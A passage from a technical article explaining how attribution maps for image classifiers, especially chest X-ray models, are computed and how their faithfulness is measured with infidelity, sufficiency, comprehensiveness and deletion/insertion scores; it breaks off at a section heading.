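# Measuring the faithfulness of attribution maps, and using them to debug medical image classifiers

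## Attribution maps and why they need checking

An attribution map is a set of numbers, one for each pixel or patch of an image, meant to show how much that part of the image contributed to one output of an image classifier. Software usually draws the numbers as colours over the original image. On a chest scan, for example, the map might show a warm-coloured patch over a suspected nodule. Attribution maps are also called heatmaps, saliency maps or relevance maps. According to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), radiologists encounter them more often than any other kind of explanation of an AI system's output.

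The colours in an attribution map are calculated separately from the diagnosis. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to calculate them, as Sarpong and Commey note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). These methods rest on different ideas of what it means for a pixel to contribute. A map can therefore look sensible and still misrepresent how the classifier reached its diagnosis.

### The classifier and its class score

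An image classifier is a function that takes pixel values and returns one number for each class. For a chest X-ray classifier, the classes are findings such as pneumonia or pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung collapse). Its developers fit the function to a large collection of labelled X-rays by adjusting millions of internal weights.

Two designs are common for image classifiers. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, layer after layer, and each filter produces a grid of responses called a feature map. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and mixes information between tokens. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses one of each, a DenseNet-121 and a ViT-B/16.

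The raw number for a class is its logit. Where the classes exclude one another, the softmax function turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

"Class score" can mean either the logit or the probability, and the probability can change when the logit does not. Suppose the logits are 2 for pneumothorax and 0 for normal, which makes the probability of pneumothorax 0.88. If a change to the image lowers the normal logit to −1 and leaves the pneumothorax logit at 2, the probability of pneumothorax rises to 0.95. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred logits for this reason. X-ray classifiers that can report several findings at once usually convert each logit separately, so a change in one finding's logit does not affect another's probability.

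### Gradients

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier, $f_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the size of each weight shows how strongly its pixel affects the score. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image $x$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the class score. The gradient map is their absolute value:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

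A large value means a small change to pixel $i$ would change the score a lot. One backward pass computes the whole map. Some implementations keep the sign of the gradient instead of taking the absolute value. Gradient times input, $x_i \, \partial f_c(x)/\partial x_i$, is signed, and for a linear classifier it equals the term $w_i x_i$ that the pixel adds to the score.

Both maps depend on the gradient at the image itself, which can be zero even where the score has risen a lot before levelling off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single pixel: $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1, so at $x=2$ both the gradient and gradient times input are zero.

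Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference image $x'$, often a black one, to the actual image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-pixel example, with $x'=0$, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the pixel receives $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the full increase in $f_c$. For any number of pixels, the values can be positive or negative and add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

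### Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also ends with signed values, by a different route. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, take the class score at the output and distribute it backwards, one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. In the basic rule, a neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes a share to each of its inputs $i$, in proportion to what that input had fed into it:

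$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the input's activation and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of the connection. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron whose relevance is 2, they receive relevances of 3 and −1. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints, chiefly that total relevance stays constant across layers, and many rules satisfy them. The choice of rule visibly changes the map. In *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images*, which used a three-class model, the "epsilon" rule, which adds a small constant to the denominator, spread relevance over much of the image, while two other rules left grid-like patterns.

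Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, goes back only as far as a late convolutional layer, usually the last. It weights each feature map $A^k$ by the average gradient of the logit with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps up and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

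$Z$ is the number of positions in the grid. The map keeps only evidence in favour of the class. The grid is coarse, 14 by 14 in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, so each cell covers about half a per cent of the image. Software then interpolates the grid to the size of the full image, which produces the smooth blobs familiar from medical papers. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* uses this method on a pneumonia classifier, from the target logit to the interpolated overlay.

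### Covering parts of the image

The remaining methods for convolutional networks can work without access to the network's internals. Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). This method covers a patch of the image, runs the classifier again and records how far the class score drops. Repeating this with the patch at different positions across the image produces the map. Some values are negative because covering a patch sometimes raises the score.

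Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover many places at once. They draw $N$ random masks $M_n$ from coarse on-off grids, smooth them, and give each pixel the average class score over the masks that left it visible:

$$S_i \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\, N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_c(x \odot M_n)\, M_n(i)$$

When the class scores are probabilities, no value in the map can be negative. A region that makes no difference to the classifier receives the average score over all masks rather than zero, and a region that is evidence against the class receives a value below that average.

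SHAP borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. The players here are regions of the image and the payoff is the class score. Add the regions one by one, note how much the score changes when region $i$ arrives, and average that change over every possible order of arrival. With $M$ regions this comes to

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

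where $v(S)$ is the expected class score when only the regions in $S$ are known. The values are signed, and they add up to the gap between the score for this image and the score expected with nothing known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that no other additive division meets three conditions: the sum comes out right, absent features get nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

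Calculating Shapley values exactly requires scoring all $2^M$ subsets of the $M$ regions, so image software groups pixels into larger regions and samples subsets of them. One shortcut is to fit a weighted linear model to the scores of randomly masked images. LIME, an older method, also fits a weighted linear model, but it chooses the weights by rule of thumb, and its values are not necessarily Shapley values.

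### Attention maps for vision transformers

In each layer of a vision transformer, attention weights set how much every token takes from every other token. It is tempting to read them as a map. Attention rollout averages the weights over the layer's parallel units, its heads, adds the identity matrix $I$ to stand for the connection that carries each token forward unchanged, and multiplies the layers together:

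$$\text{rollout} = \prod_{b}\Big(I + \mathbb{E}_h A^{(b)}\Big)$$

The network computes its output from the classification token, and that token's row then gives one non-negative value per patch. The formula does not depend on the class, so an image's rollout map is the same for pneumonia as for pneumothorax.

In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) make the map class-specific. Before multiplying the layers together, they replace the attention weights with the positive part of the product of the class score's gradient and an LRP-style relevance, both of which depend on the class. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) explains that this is needed because a token can receive a lot of attention without being important for the final class.

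| Method | Sign of the values | Class in the formula? | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Absolute value in the original form | Yes | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | Signed | Yes | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Signed | Yes | Gradients |
| LRP | Signed under the basic rule | Yes | All layers |
| Grad-CAM | Positive only | Yes | One layer and its gradients |
| Occlusion | Signed | Yes | Outputs only |
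| RISE | Non-negative | Yes | Outputs only |
| SHAP, LIME | Signed | Yes | Outputs only in the general versions |
| Attention rollout | Non-negative | No | Attention weights |
| Chefer and colleagues' relevance | Non-negative | Yes | All layers |

An attribution method whose formula includes the class can still produce similar maps for different classes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, fine-grained gradient visualisations of the two classes were almost identical, while Grad-CAM separated the animals. Chefer and colleagues report that gradient times input and integrated gradients also give similar maps regardless of the class.

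### One prediction, several maps

The methods compute different quantities, so they can disagree even when none contains a mistake. For example, an X-ray might show both the visible edge of a collapsed lung and the tube that doctors insert to drain the air. A classifier might give pneumothorax a probability of 0.9 if it receives at least one of these regions and 0.1 if it receives neither.

When occlusion covers the lung edge, the score stays at 0.9 because the tube is still visible. Covering only the tube doesn't change the score either, so both regions get zero and the map is blank. SHAP averages each region's contribution over the possible orders of adding the regions. Whichever region comes first raises the score by 0.8 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.4. Both calculations are correct, but occlusion measures how much the score drops when one region is removed, while SHAP measures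 how much adding a region raises the score on average.

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where integrated gradients and the Shapley averaging used in SHAP produce different results. The score is the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a reference of zero for both. Integrated gradients credits $x_1$ with the entire score because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the path from the reference. Shapley averaging credits each input with half. The researchers call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

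A single attribution method can give different answers depending on the reference input. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the score $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients splits the credit equally between the two inputs when the reference is (0, 0), but gives it all to $x_2$ when the reference is (1, 0), because only $x_2$ changes.

Attribution methods disagree on real classifiers as well as on these toy functions. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction (1 would mean identical rankings). *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) compared the highest-ranked pixels from LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM maps across the test images of MIMIC-CXR, a large research collection of chest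 X-rays, and found consistently low overlap.

### Shortcuts and the missing answer key

Sarpong and Commey state that there is no ground-truth attribution to measure against, so we can't settle such disagreements by checking each map against a record of the pixels the network used. A radiologist can outline the collapsed lung on the film, but that outline marks the disease, and the classifier may have used something else.

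If a map for pneumothorax highlights a corner of the film, far from the lung, either the classifier relies on something in that corner or the attribution method is wrong, and a developer cannot tell which from the map alone. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for a way to test their own method.

The first possibility is realistic because classifiers learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the collected data but have no stable medical link to the disease. For instance, pneumothorax classifiers have learned to rely on the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition. Such a classifier scores well on X-rays of treated patients but may miss the condition in patients who don't have a drain yet, who most need the diagnosis.

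If most of a hospital's pneumothorax images contain drains, accuracy measured on images from that hospital will not reveal that a classifier relies on the drain. An attribution map might, if it is faithful, meaning that it accurately shows what the classifier did. A bright spot on the drain would prompt the developer to check the training data. But a map can also highlight the lung while the classifier relies on the drain. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* considers this the more worrying error, since nobody can tell such a map from a faithful one by looking at it. The same review warns clinicians whose tools produce conflicting maps against picking the one that fits their own reading of the film, which would teach them nothing about the classifier.

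## What it means for an attribution map to be faithful

A widely used definition of faithfulness comes from research on text classifiers. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, and plausible when people find it convincing.

An attribution map can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies on a metal marker in the corner of the film, because the ward with the sickest patients uses that marker. One film shows both the marker and a cloudy patch in the right lung, and the classifier predicts pneumonia because of the marker. A map that highlights the cloudy patch is plausible but unfaithful, while a faithful map would highlight the marker, which a radiologist might well mistake for a software fault.

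A localisation score, which measures how much a map overlaps a region an expert has outlined, would rank the wrong map higher here, giving the lung map a high score and the marker map zero. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgement or labels to evaluate faithfulness at all. People who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation of it would not need the explanation, and human labels reflect what the model should have done rather than what it did.

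Faithfulness is also separate from the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier reports pneumonia in a healthy patient because of the marker, there is no lesion to outline, but a faithful map still highlights the marker. Maps of wrong predictions are often the interesting ones for a developer looking for faults.

Attribution maps can help doctors make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool for a text classifier that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn that highlighted punctuation signals an error and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answer.

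Robustness, meaning that the map changes little when the image changes little, is easier to confuse with faithfulness. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the lack of it as the largest change in the map $\Phi$ within a small distance $r$ of the image $x$:

$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\ \|\Phi(y)-\Phi(x)\|$$

A map that is identical for every image scores a perfect zero and contains no information about the classifier. Robustness and faithfulness can improve together, however. Yeh and colleagues found that a moderate amount of averaging over slightly altered copies of the image usually made a map both more robust and more faithful by their own measure. Terms also vary confusingly between papers. According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), what one paper calls robustness, another may call stability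 or even fidelity.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will not match what the model did. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input, instead of collecting counterexamples to show that it is "not faithful". This requires a numerical score, and researchers have proposed several.

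### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Yeh and colleagues' own measure, infidelity, tests whether the values in a map predict how the class score responds when the image changes. Write $f(x)$ for the class score and $I$ for a random change that the evaluator subtracts from the image. Infidelity is

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^\top \Phi - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

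The first term is the drop in the score that the map predicts, which is the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by its value in the map. The bracket is the actual drop. If the map predicts a drop of 0.2 and the score falls by 0.5, the squared error is 0.09. The infidelity is the average of this error over many random changes, and lower is better. The formula suits maps whose values are rates of change, like the gradient. Yeh and colleagues adjust it for maps that already include the multiplication by the pixel's value, such as gradient times input, and recommend comparing the two kinds of map separately.

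DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers, start from a selected part of the input, $R$, which they call a rationale. In their work $R$ is a set of words. For an image it would be a set of pixels or regions, usually the highest-ranked ones in a map. They run the classifier again without $R$, and then with nothing except $R$:

$$\mathrm{comp}(R) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{suff}(R) = f(x) - f(x_R)$$

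Comprehensiveness is the drop in the classifier's score after removing $R$, the region that supposedly drove its answer, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything except $R$, so a low value is good. If sufficiency is zero, $R$ alone gives the full score. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing $R$ raises the score.

These formulas need a cut-off for how many pixels count as highly ranked. DeYoung and colleagues average over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, so their measures closely resemble the deletion and insertion scores used for images. At any single cut-off, the formulas don't use the map's values inside $R$. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, point out that two maps with the same top words therefore get the same score even if they weight those words quite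 differently. Their alternative removes part of each word's numerical representation, in proportion to the word's value in the map.

DeYoung and colleagues found that these measures can disagree with human judgement. They compared attention weights with LIME on seven text datasets where people had marked the passages that supported the right answer. Attention agreed better with the human marks on five of the datasets, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all seven. On movie reviews, attention scored 0.417 for agreement with people and 0.129 for comprehensiveness, while LIME scored 0.280 and 0.187. Random rankings scored 0.259 and 0.058.

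### The same maps in opposite orders

The three formulas can also conflict with one another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a small example. Picture an image with four regions and a class score of 20 when all four are visible. Removing region 1 alone lowers the score by 12. Removing region 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. The score with only two regions visible depends on the pair:

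- Regions 1 and 2 together score 1.
- Regions 3 and 4 together score 6.
- Regions 2 and 3 together score 7.
- Regions 1 and 4 together score 5.

We compare three maps of this image. Here we compute infidelity by removing one region at a time, and the other two measures by using each map's two highest-ranked regions.

| Map (values for regions 1 to 4) | Top two regions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
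|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each of the three maps ranks first on one measure. Map B beats map C on sufficiency because keeping only regions 2 and 3 gives a score of 7, while keeping only regions 3 and 4 gives 6. Map C beats map B on comprehensiveness because removing regions 3 and 4 leaves a score of 1, while removing regions 2 and 3 leaves 5. Map A has zero infidelity because it lists the effect of removing each region individually, but its top two regions do badly on the other two measures.

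The classifier in this example behaves normally. Adding a region never lowers the score, and dividing the scores by 20 gives ordinary probabilities. The conflict arises because the regions interact, so the effect of removing one region poorly predicts how a pair affects the score.

### When either of two regions is enough

Redundancy is the simplest interaction that causes trouble, and the earlier pneumothorax example, where the classifier needed either the lung edge or the chest drain, is a case of it. Strip that example down to two inputs, with $f = \max(a,b)$ and $a=b=1$, and let removal set an input to zero. For the set $\{a\}$,

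$$\mathrm{comp}(\{a\}) = \max(1,1) - \max(0,1) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{suff}(\{a\}) = \max(1,1) - \max(1,0) = 0$$

A comprehensiveness of zero means that removing $a$ doesn't change the classifier's score, so by that measure $a$ is worthless as an explanation. A sufficiency of zero is a perfect result, because it means that $a$ alone gives the full score. The results are reversed for $f=\min(a,b)$, where the classifier needs both inputs, because the score falls to zero whether $a$ is removed or is the only input kept.

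Marking both inputs, $\{a,b\}$, gets the best possible score on both measures, whether $f$ is the maximum or the minimum, but so would marking the entire image, for almost any classifier. An evaluator therefore has to limit the size of $R$ to get a useful explanation, and a limit of one region brings the conflict back.

*GCE-MIL* (2026), a paper on classifiers for scanned tissue slides, notes that one diagnostic region can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, because the rest of the slide contains another. This can happen when a slide has several patches of tumour. The paper also describes the reverse case, where a region is necessary but not sufficient because the classifier also needs the tissue around it.

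Infidelity does no better with $\max(a,b)$. If the evaluator removes only one input at a time, the score never falls, so a blank map has an infidelity of zero. If the evaluator also removes both together, the score drops by 0, 0 and 1 across the three removals. No map can match all three drops, because the first two require each input's value to be zero and the third requires the values to add up to 1. If the three removals are equally likely, the best map gives each input ⅓ and has an infidelity of 1/9.

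Evaluations of attribution maps usually assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg list. It fails when either of two parts would have been enough for the prediction. A map with one number per pixel cannot express this, however well the software computes the numbers.

### When a region only cancels noise

A suppressor is a feature that tells the classifier nothing about the disease by itself but helps it to read another feature. Suppose $x_1$ is the brightness of a lung region, which depends on the disease and on the exposure of the film, and $x_2$ is the brightness of an empty corner, which depends only on the exposure:

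$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}, \qquad f = x_1 - x_2 = \text{signal}$$

If exposure varies independently of disease, the corner of the image can't be used on its own to diagnose anything, but the classifier uses it to correct for exposure. With a signal of 1 and noise of 2, the classifier subtracts the corner's value of 2 from 3 to get 1. Without the corner, it would return 3.

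By the infidelity measure, a faithful map should mark the corner. The map $(1, -1)$ predicts every change in the score exactly, so its infidelity is zero. The map $(1, 0)$ leaves the corner out, so whenever the corner changes, its prediction is wrong by the amount of that change. It is still wrong when the test is restricted to realistic films, where a change in exposure alters both regions together.

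Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider it a serious fault that attribution methods mark suppressors, which are features that help the classifier but have no statistical association with the target, here the disease. They argue that a method is fit for the usual purposes of explanation only if every feature it marks has such an association. They call this the statistical association property. Gradients, LRP, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all lack it. Removal tests do not reveal the problem, because removing a suppressor makes the classifier less accurate, so a map that marks the suppressor appears faithful.

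Haufe and colleagues argue that attribution maps can lead people to wrong conclusions about a model. A radiologist who sees a mammography map highlight tissue that has no link to cancer may reject a sound classifier. An auditor who sees importance assigned to a patient's sex may conclude that the model exploits it, when the model may be removing the influence of sex from another measurement. They give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading.

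They also question what "using a feature" means. If someone changes the exposure of the film in the example above, both brightness values move together and the output stays the same. In that sense the classifier ignores exposure, and it does so by giving weight to the corner. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, call marks on suppressors false positives and offer a method for reducing them. The method builds on Pattern, an older technique for linear models that relates the model's output to each input separately. In the example the output varies with $x_1$ but is unrelated to $x_2$, so Pattern leaves the corner blank.

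The opposing view is that an explanation of a model should describe the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend this view for most uses of explanation, though not all, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They compare two ways of computing Shapley values, which differ in how they treat features missing from a subset. "Interventional" values fill in the missing features independently of the known ones. "Observational" values fill them in using the relationships between features in the data, so a feature the model never reads can still receive credit.

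The interventional and observational rankings each did better in one of the researchers' two tests. In the first, they used a model of loan defaults and reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking recovered more of the true genes. The choice of ranking depends on whether someone needs to understand the model, like a rejected loan applicant, or the disease, like a biologist who cares little which model found the genes.

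The interventional and observational versions both give the corner a nonzero value, so choosing between them does not settle the suppressor question. If signal and noise follow independent normal distributions with mean zero and equal variance, the interventional values for the film above are 3 for the lung region and −2 for the corner, and the observational values are 1.25 and −0.25. Being "true to the data" in Chen and colleagues' sense is therefore a weaker requirement than Haufe and colleagues'.

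Requiring the statistical association property also has a drawback. As *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out, features can carry information together that none of them carries alone. Suppose a disease is present exactly when a film shows one of two signs but not both, and each sign appears at random on half of all films. Neither sign alone predicts the disease, so a method with this property would have to leave both unmarked, even though together they determine the diagnosis.

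Much of the dispute disappears once it is clear what the map is supposed to show. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes two meanings of a feature's importance, its influence on the model's decision and its statistical relation to the target. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of every feature the model uses, for instance to remove the features it doesn't use. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition concerns the model, so under it a faithful map should mark the corner.

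Haufe and colleagues establish that a feature marked by an attribution map is not necessarily a shortcut. A classifier might use a hospital's watermark to predict the disease, or only to cancel out some other difference between images. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that "correcting" a classifier of the second kind could lower its accuracy for no benefit, and that attribution maps alone cannot distinguish the two. The developer also has to examine the data, starting with whether the watermark is more common in images with the disease.

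### Choosing a measure for a purpose

Shanklin and colleagues offer a general account of why the measures disagree. They write each one in a common form, here slightly simplified:

$$\mathrm{Faith} = \mathcal{A}_{x'\sim\nu}\big[\ell\big(f(x), f(x')\big)\big]$$

An evaluator chooses which altered images $x'$ to compare with the original ($\nu$), how to assess the classifier's response to each one ($\ell$), and how to combine the assessments into one number ($\mathcal{A}$). The evaluator uses the attribution map to choose the images, to assess the responses, or both. Eight published measures fit this form, including the insertion score and the four in this table.

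| Measure | Images to compare with the original | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The image minus a random change | Squared gap between predicted and actual drop, with a minus sign | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | The image without a random set of features of fixed size | The actual drop, paired with the sum of the map's values for that set | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The image without the selected regions | The drop in the score | Mean (of one comparison) |
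| Sufficiency | The selected regions alone | The drop in the score, with a minus sign | Mean (of one comparison) |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that asking for an accurate report of what the model did is an incomplete instruction. Highlighted regions on a film might mean that the score depends on those regions, or that those regions are enough to produce it, and the picture doesn't show which. Someone has to decide what the highlighting is supposed to mean before anyone can check whether it is accurate. They argue that the intended use of the map should justify that decision.

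American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose those reasons. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Past late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons would list the late payments and the applications. Yet correcting either of the two unlisted factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. The listed reasons are right if the notice is meant to divide up responsibility for the score, but a poor choice if it is meant to help applicants find errors in their records.

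Sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure different properties. For $\max(a,b)$, both can be calculated exactly and still give opposite results for $\{a\}$, so more careful measurement can't bring them into agreement. This contradicts the rival view that one measure captures faithfulness and the others measure the same quantity with error, since more careful measurement should then reduce the disagreement.

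Infidelity is a family of measures, one for each way of choosing the random changes. Yeh and colleagues prove that with tiny changes to one pixel at a time, the best map is the gradient. When the changes set single pixels to zero, the best map, once multiplied by the pixel values, is occlusion with a one-pixel patch. A particular weighting of random subsets leads in the same way to Shapley values. An evaluator who prefers infidelity because it tests the map's actual values, and not just a selection of regions, therefore still faces the same choice as before. Sarpong and Commey similarly conclude that asking which of two attribution methods is correct usually amounts to asking which set of mathematical conditions one prefers.

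Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight measures share one standard of accuracy, which is how the score responds to altered inputs. Their case is weaker in two places. First, their framework admits only measures of that type, so it leaves out tests that retrain the model. Second, a researcher who thinks faithfulness concerns the network's internal computation could still regard all eight as imperfect substitutes, because two classifiers that return identical scores for every image would get identical results on all of them, even if they worked differently inside. Jacovi and Goldberg note that evaluations often assume that models with the same predictions have the same reasoning.

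Some disagreements between measures come from errors. If an evaluator blacks out a region and the classifier reacts to the black patch, the drop in the score misrepresents how much the region mattered. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement affects what is being measured or how well it is measured, and say the answer may vary with the setting.

Defining faithfulness by a map's intended use also carries a risk. Haufe and colleagues cite the concern that developers can make their own attribution method look faithful by picking a favourable measure. Stating the purpose and the measure before computing any scores would limit this risk.

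A developer who suspects that a pneumothorax classifier relies on chest drains can use comprehensiveness to check for missed cases and sufficiency to check for false alarms. In the earlier example, where either the lung edge or the drain was enough, the drain's comprehensiveness is zero, so the classifier would still have caught this patient's collapsed lung before treatment. The drain's sufficiency is also zero, which is a perfect score, so the same classifier would raise a false alarm for a patient whose lung has re-expanded but who still has the drain in place.

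## How deletion and insertion scores are computed

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both depend on how much of the image counts as highly ranked. Deletion and insertion scores are instead computed over a range of amounts, from none of the image to all of it. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) describe them in *Back to the Baseline* as the most popular measures of faithfulness for attribution maps.

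### From flipped pixels to area scores

Bach and colleagues, who developed LRP, also devised the test behind these scores. They used images of handwritten digits whose pixels were either on or off, so they could erase a pixel's information by flipping it. If the map ranks pixels correctly by importance, flipping the highest-ranked ones should quickly lower the class score.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and filled the squares with random colours one after another, starting with the highest-ranked. They called this order "most relevant first" (MoRF) and scored a map by the average drop in the class score over $L$ replacements:

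$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big[f(x) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}\big)\Big]$$

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a larger value is better. LRP had a larger AOPC than both gradient maps and deconvolution, an older technique, on 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. Although Samek and colleagues replaced only the first 100 squares, or 15.7% of each image, running two configurations took about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation.

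They also tried the opposite order, "least relevant first" (LeRF). Here a good map should leave the class score almost unchanged until late in the process. The average gap between the two curves is the area between perturbation curves:

$$\mathrm{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big[f\big(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{LeRF}}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}\big)\Big]$$

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) found that the two orders can rank attribution methods differently. They proposed using the gap between the curves, which they call symmetric relevance gain.

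*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) measured the area under the most-relevant-first curve, so a lower score was better. In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues used the same area to evaluate RISE, calling it the deletion score, and added the insertion score. All these names are still in use. A catalogue by the German research centre DFKI lists studies that report the area over the curve, under it, or between two curves.

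### The calculation

The deletion score for one image takes five steps:

1. Compute the attribution map for one class and rank the pixels or patches from highest to lowest.
2. Run the classifier on the untouched image and record the class score.
3. Replace the next batch of highest-ranked pixels, run the classifier again and record the score of the same class.
4. Repeat until no original pixels remain.
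5. Plot the recorded scores against the fraction of the image replaced, and take the area under the curve.

The insertion score reverses the replacement. The evaluator starts with an emptied image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. If $R_k$ stands for the first $k$ of $n$ equal batches in the ranking, the two scores are

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f(x_{\setminus R_{k-1}}) + f(x_{\setminus R_k})}{2}, \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f(x_{R_{k-1}}) + f(x_{R_k})}{2}$$

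As before, $x_{\setminus R}$ is the image without $R$, and $x_R$ is the image with only $R$. The formulas use the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points on the curve with straight lines.

Petsiuk and colleagues used different replacement pixels for the two scores. For deletion they set pixels to zero, because a good classifier can infer the detail lost by blurring a small region from its surroundings, so blurring hardly lowers the class score. For insertion they started from a blurred copy of the image, because a classifier might mistake an oval patch restored on a plain canvas for a balloon.

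When an evaluator uses the same replacement for deletion and insertion, the insertion curve is the least-relevant-first curve read backwards. For example, removing the lowest-ranked quarter of an image produces the same picture as restoring the highest-ranked three quarters. The insertion score minus the deletion score is therefore the area between the least-relevant-first curve and the deletion curve.

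The term "deletion score" can be misleading because papers define it differently. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, so a higher deletion score is better. In most other papers, that quantity would be closer to an insertion score.

### An example with four patches

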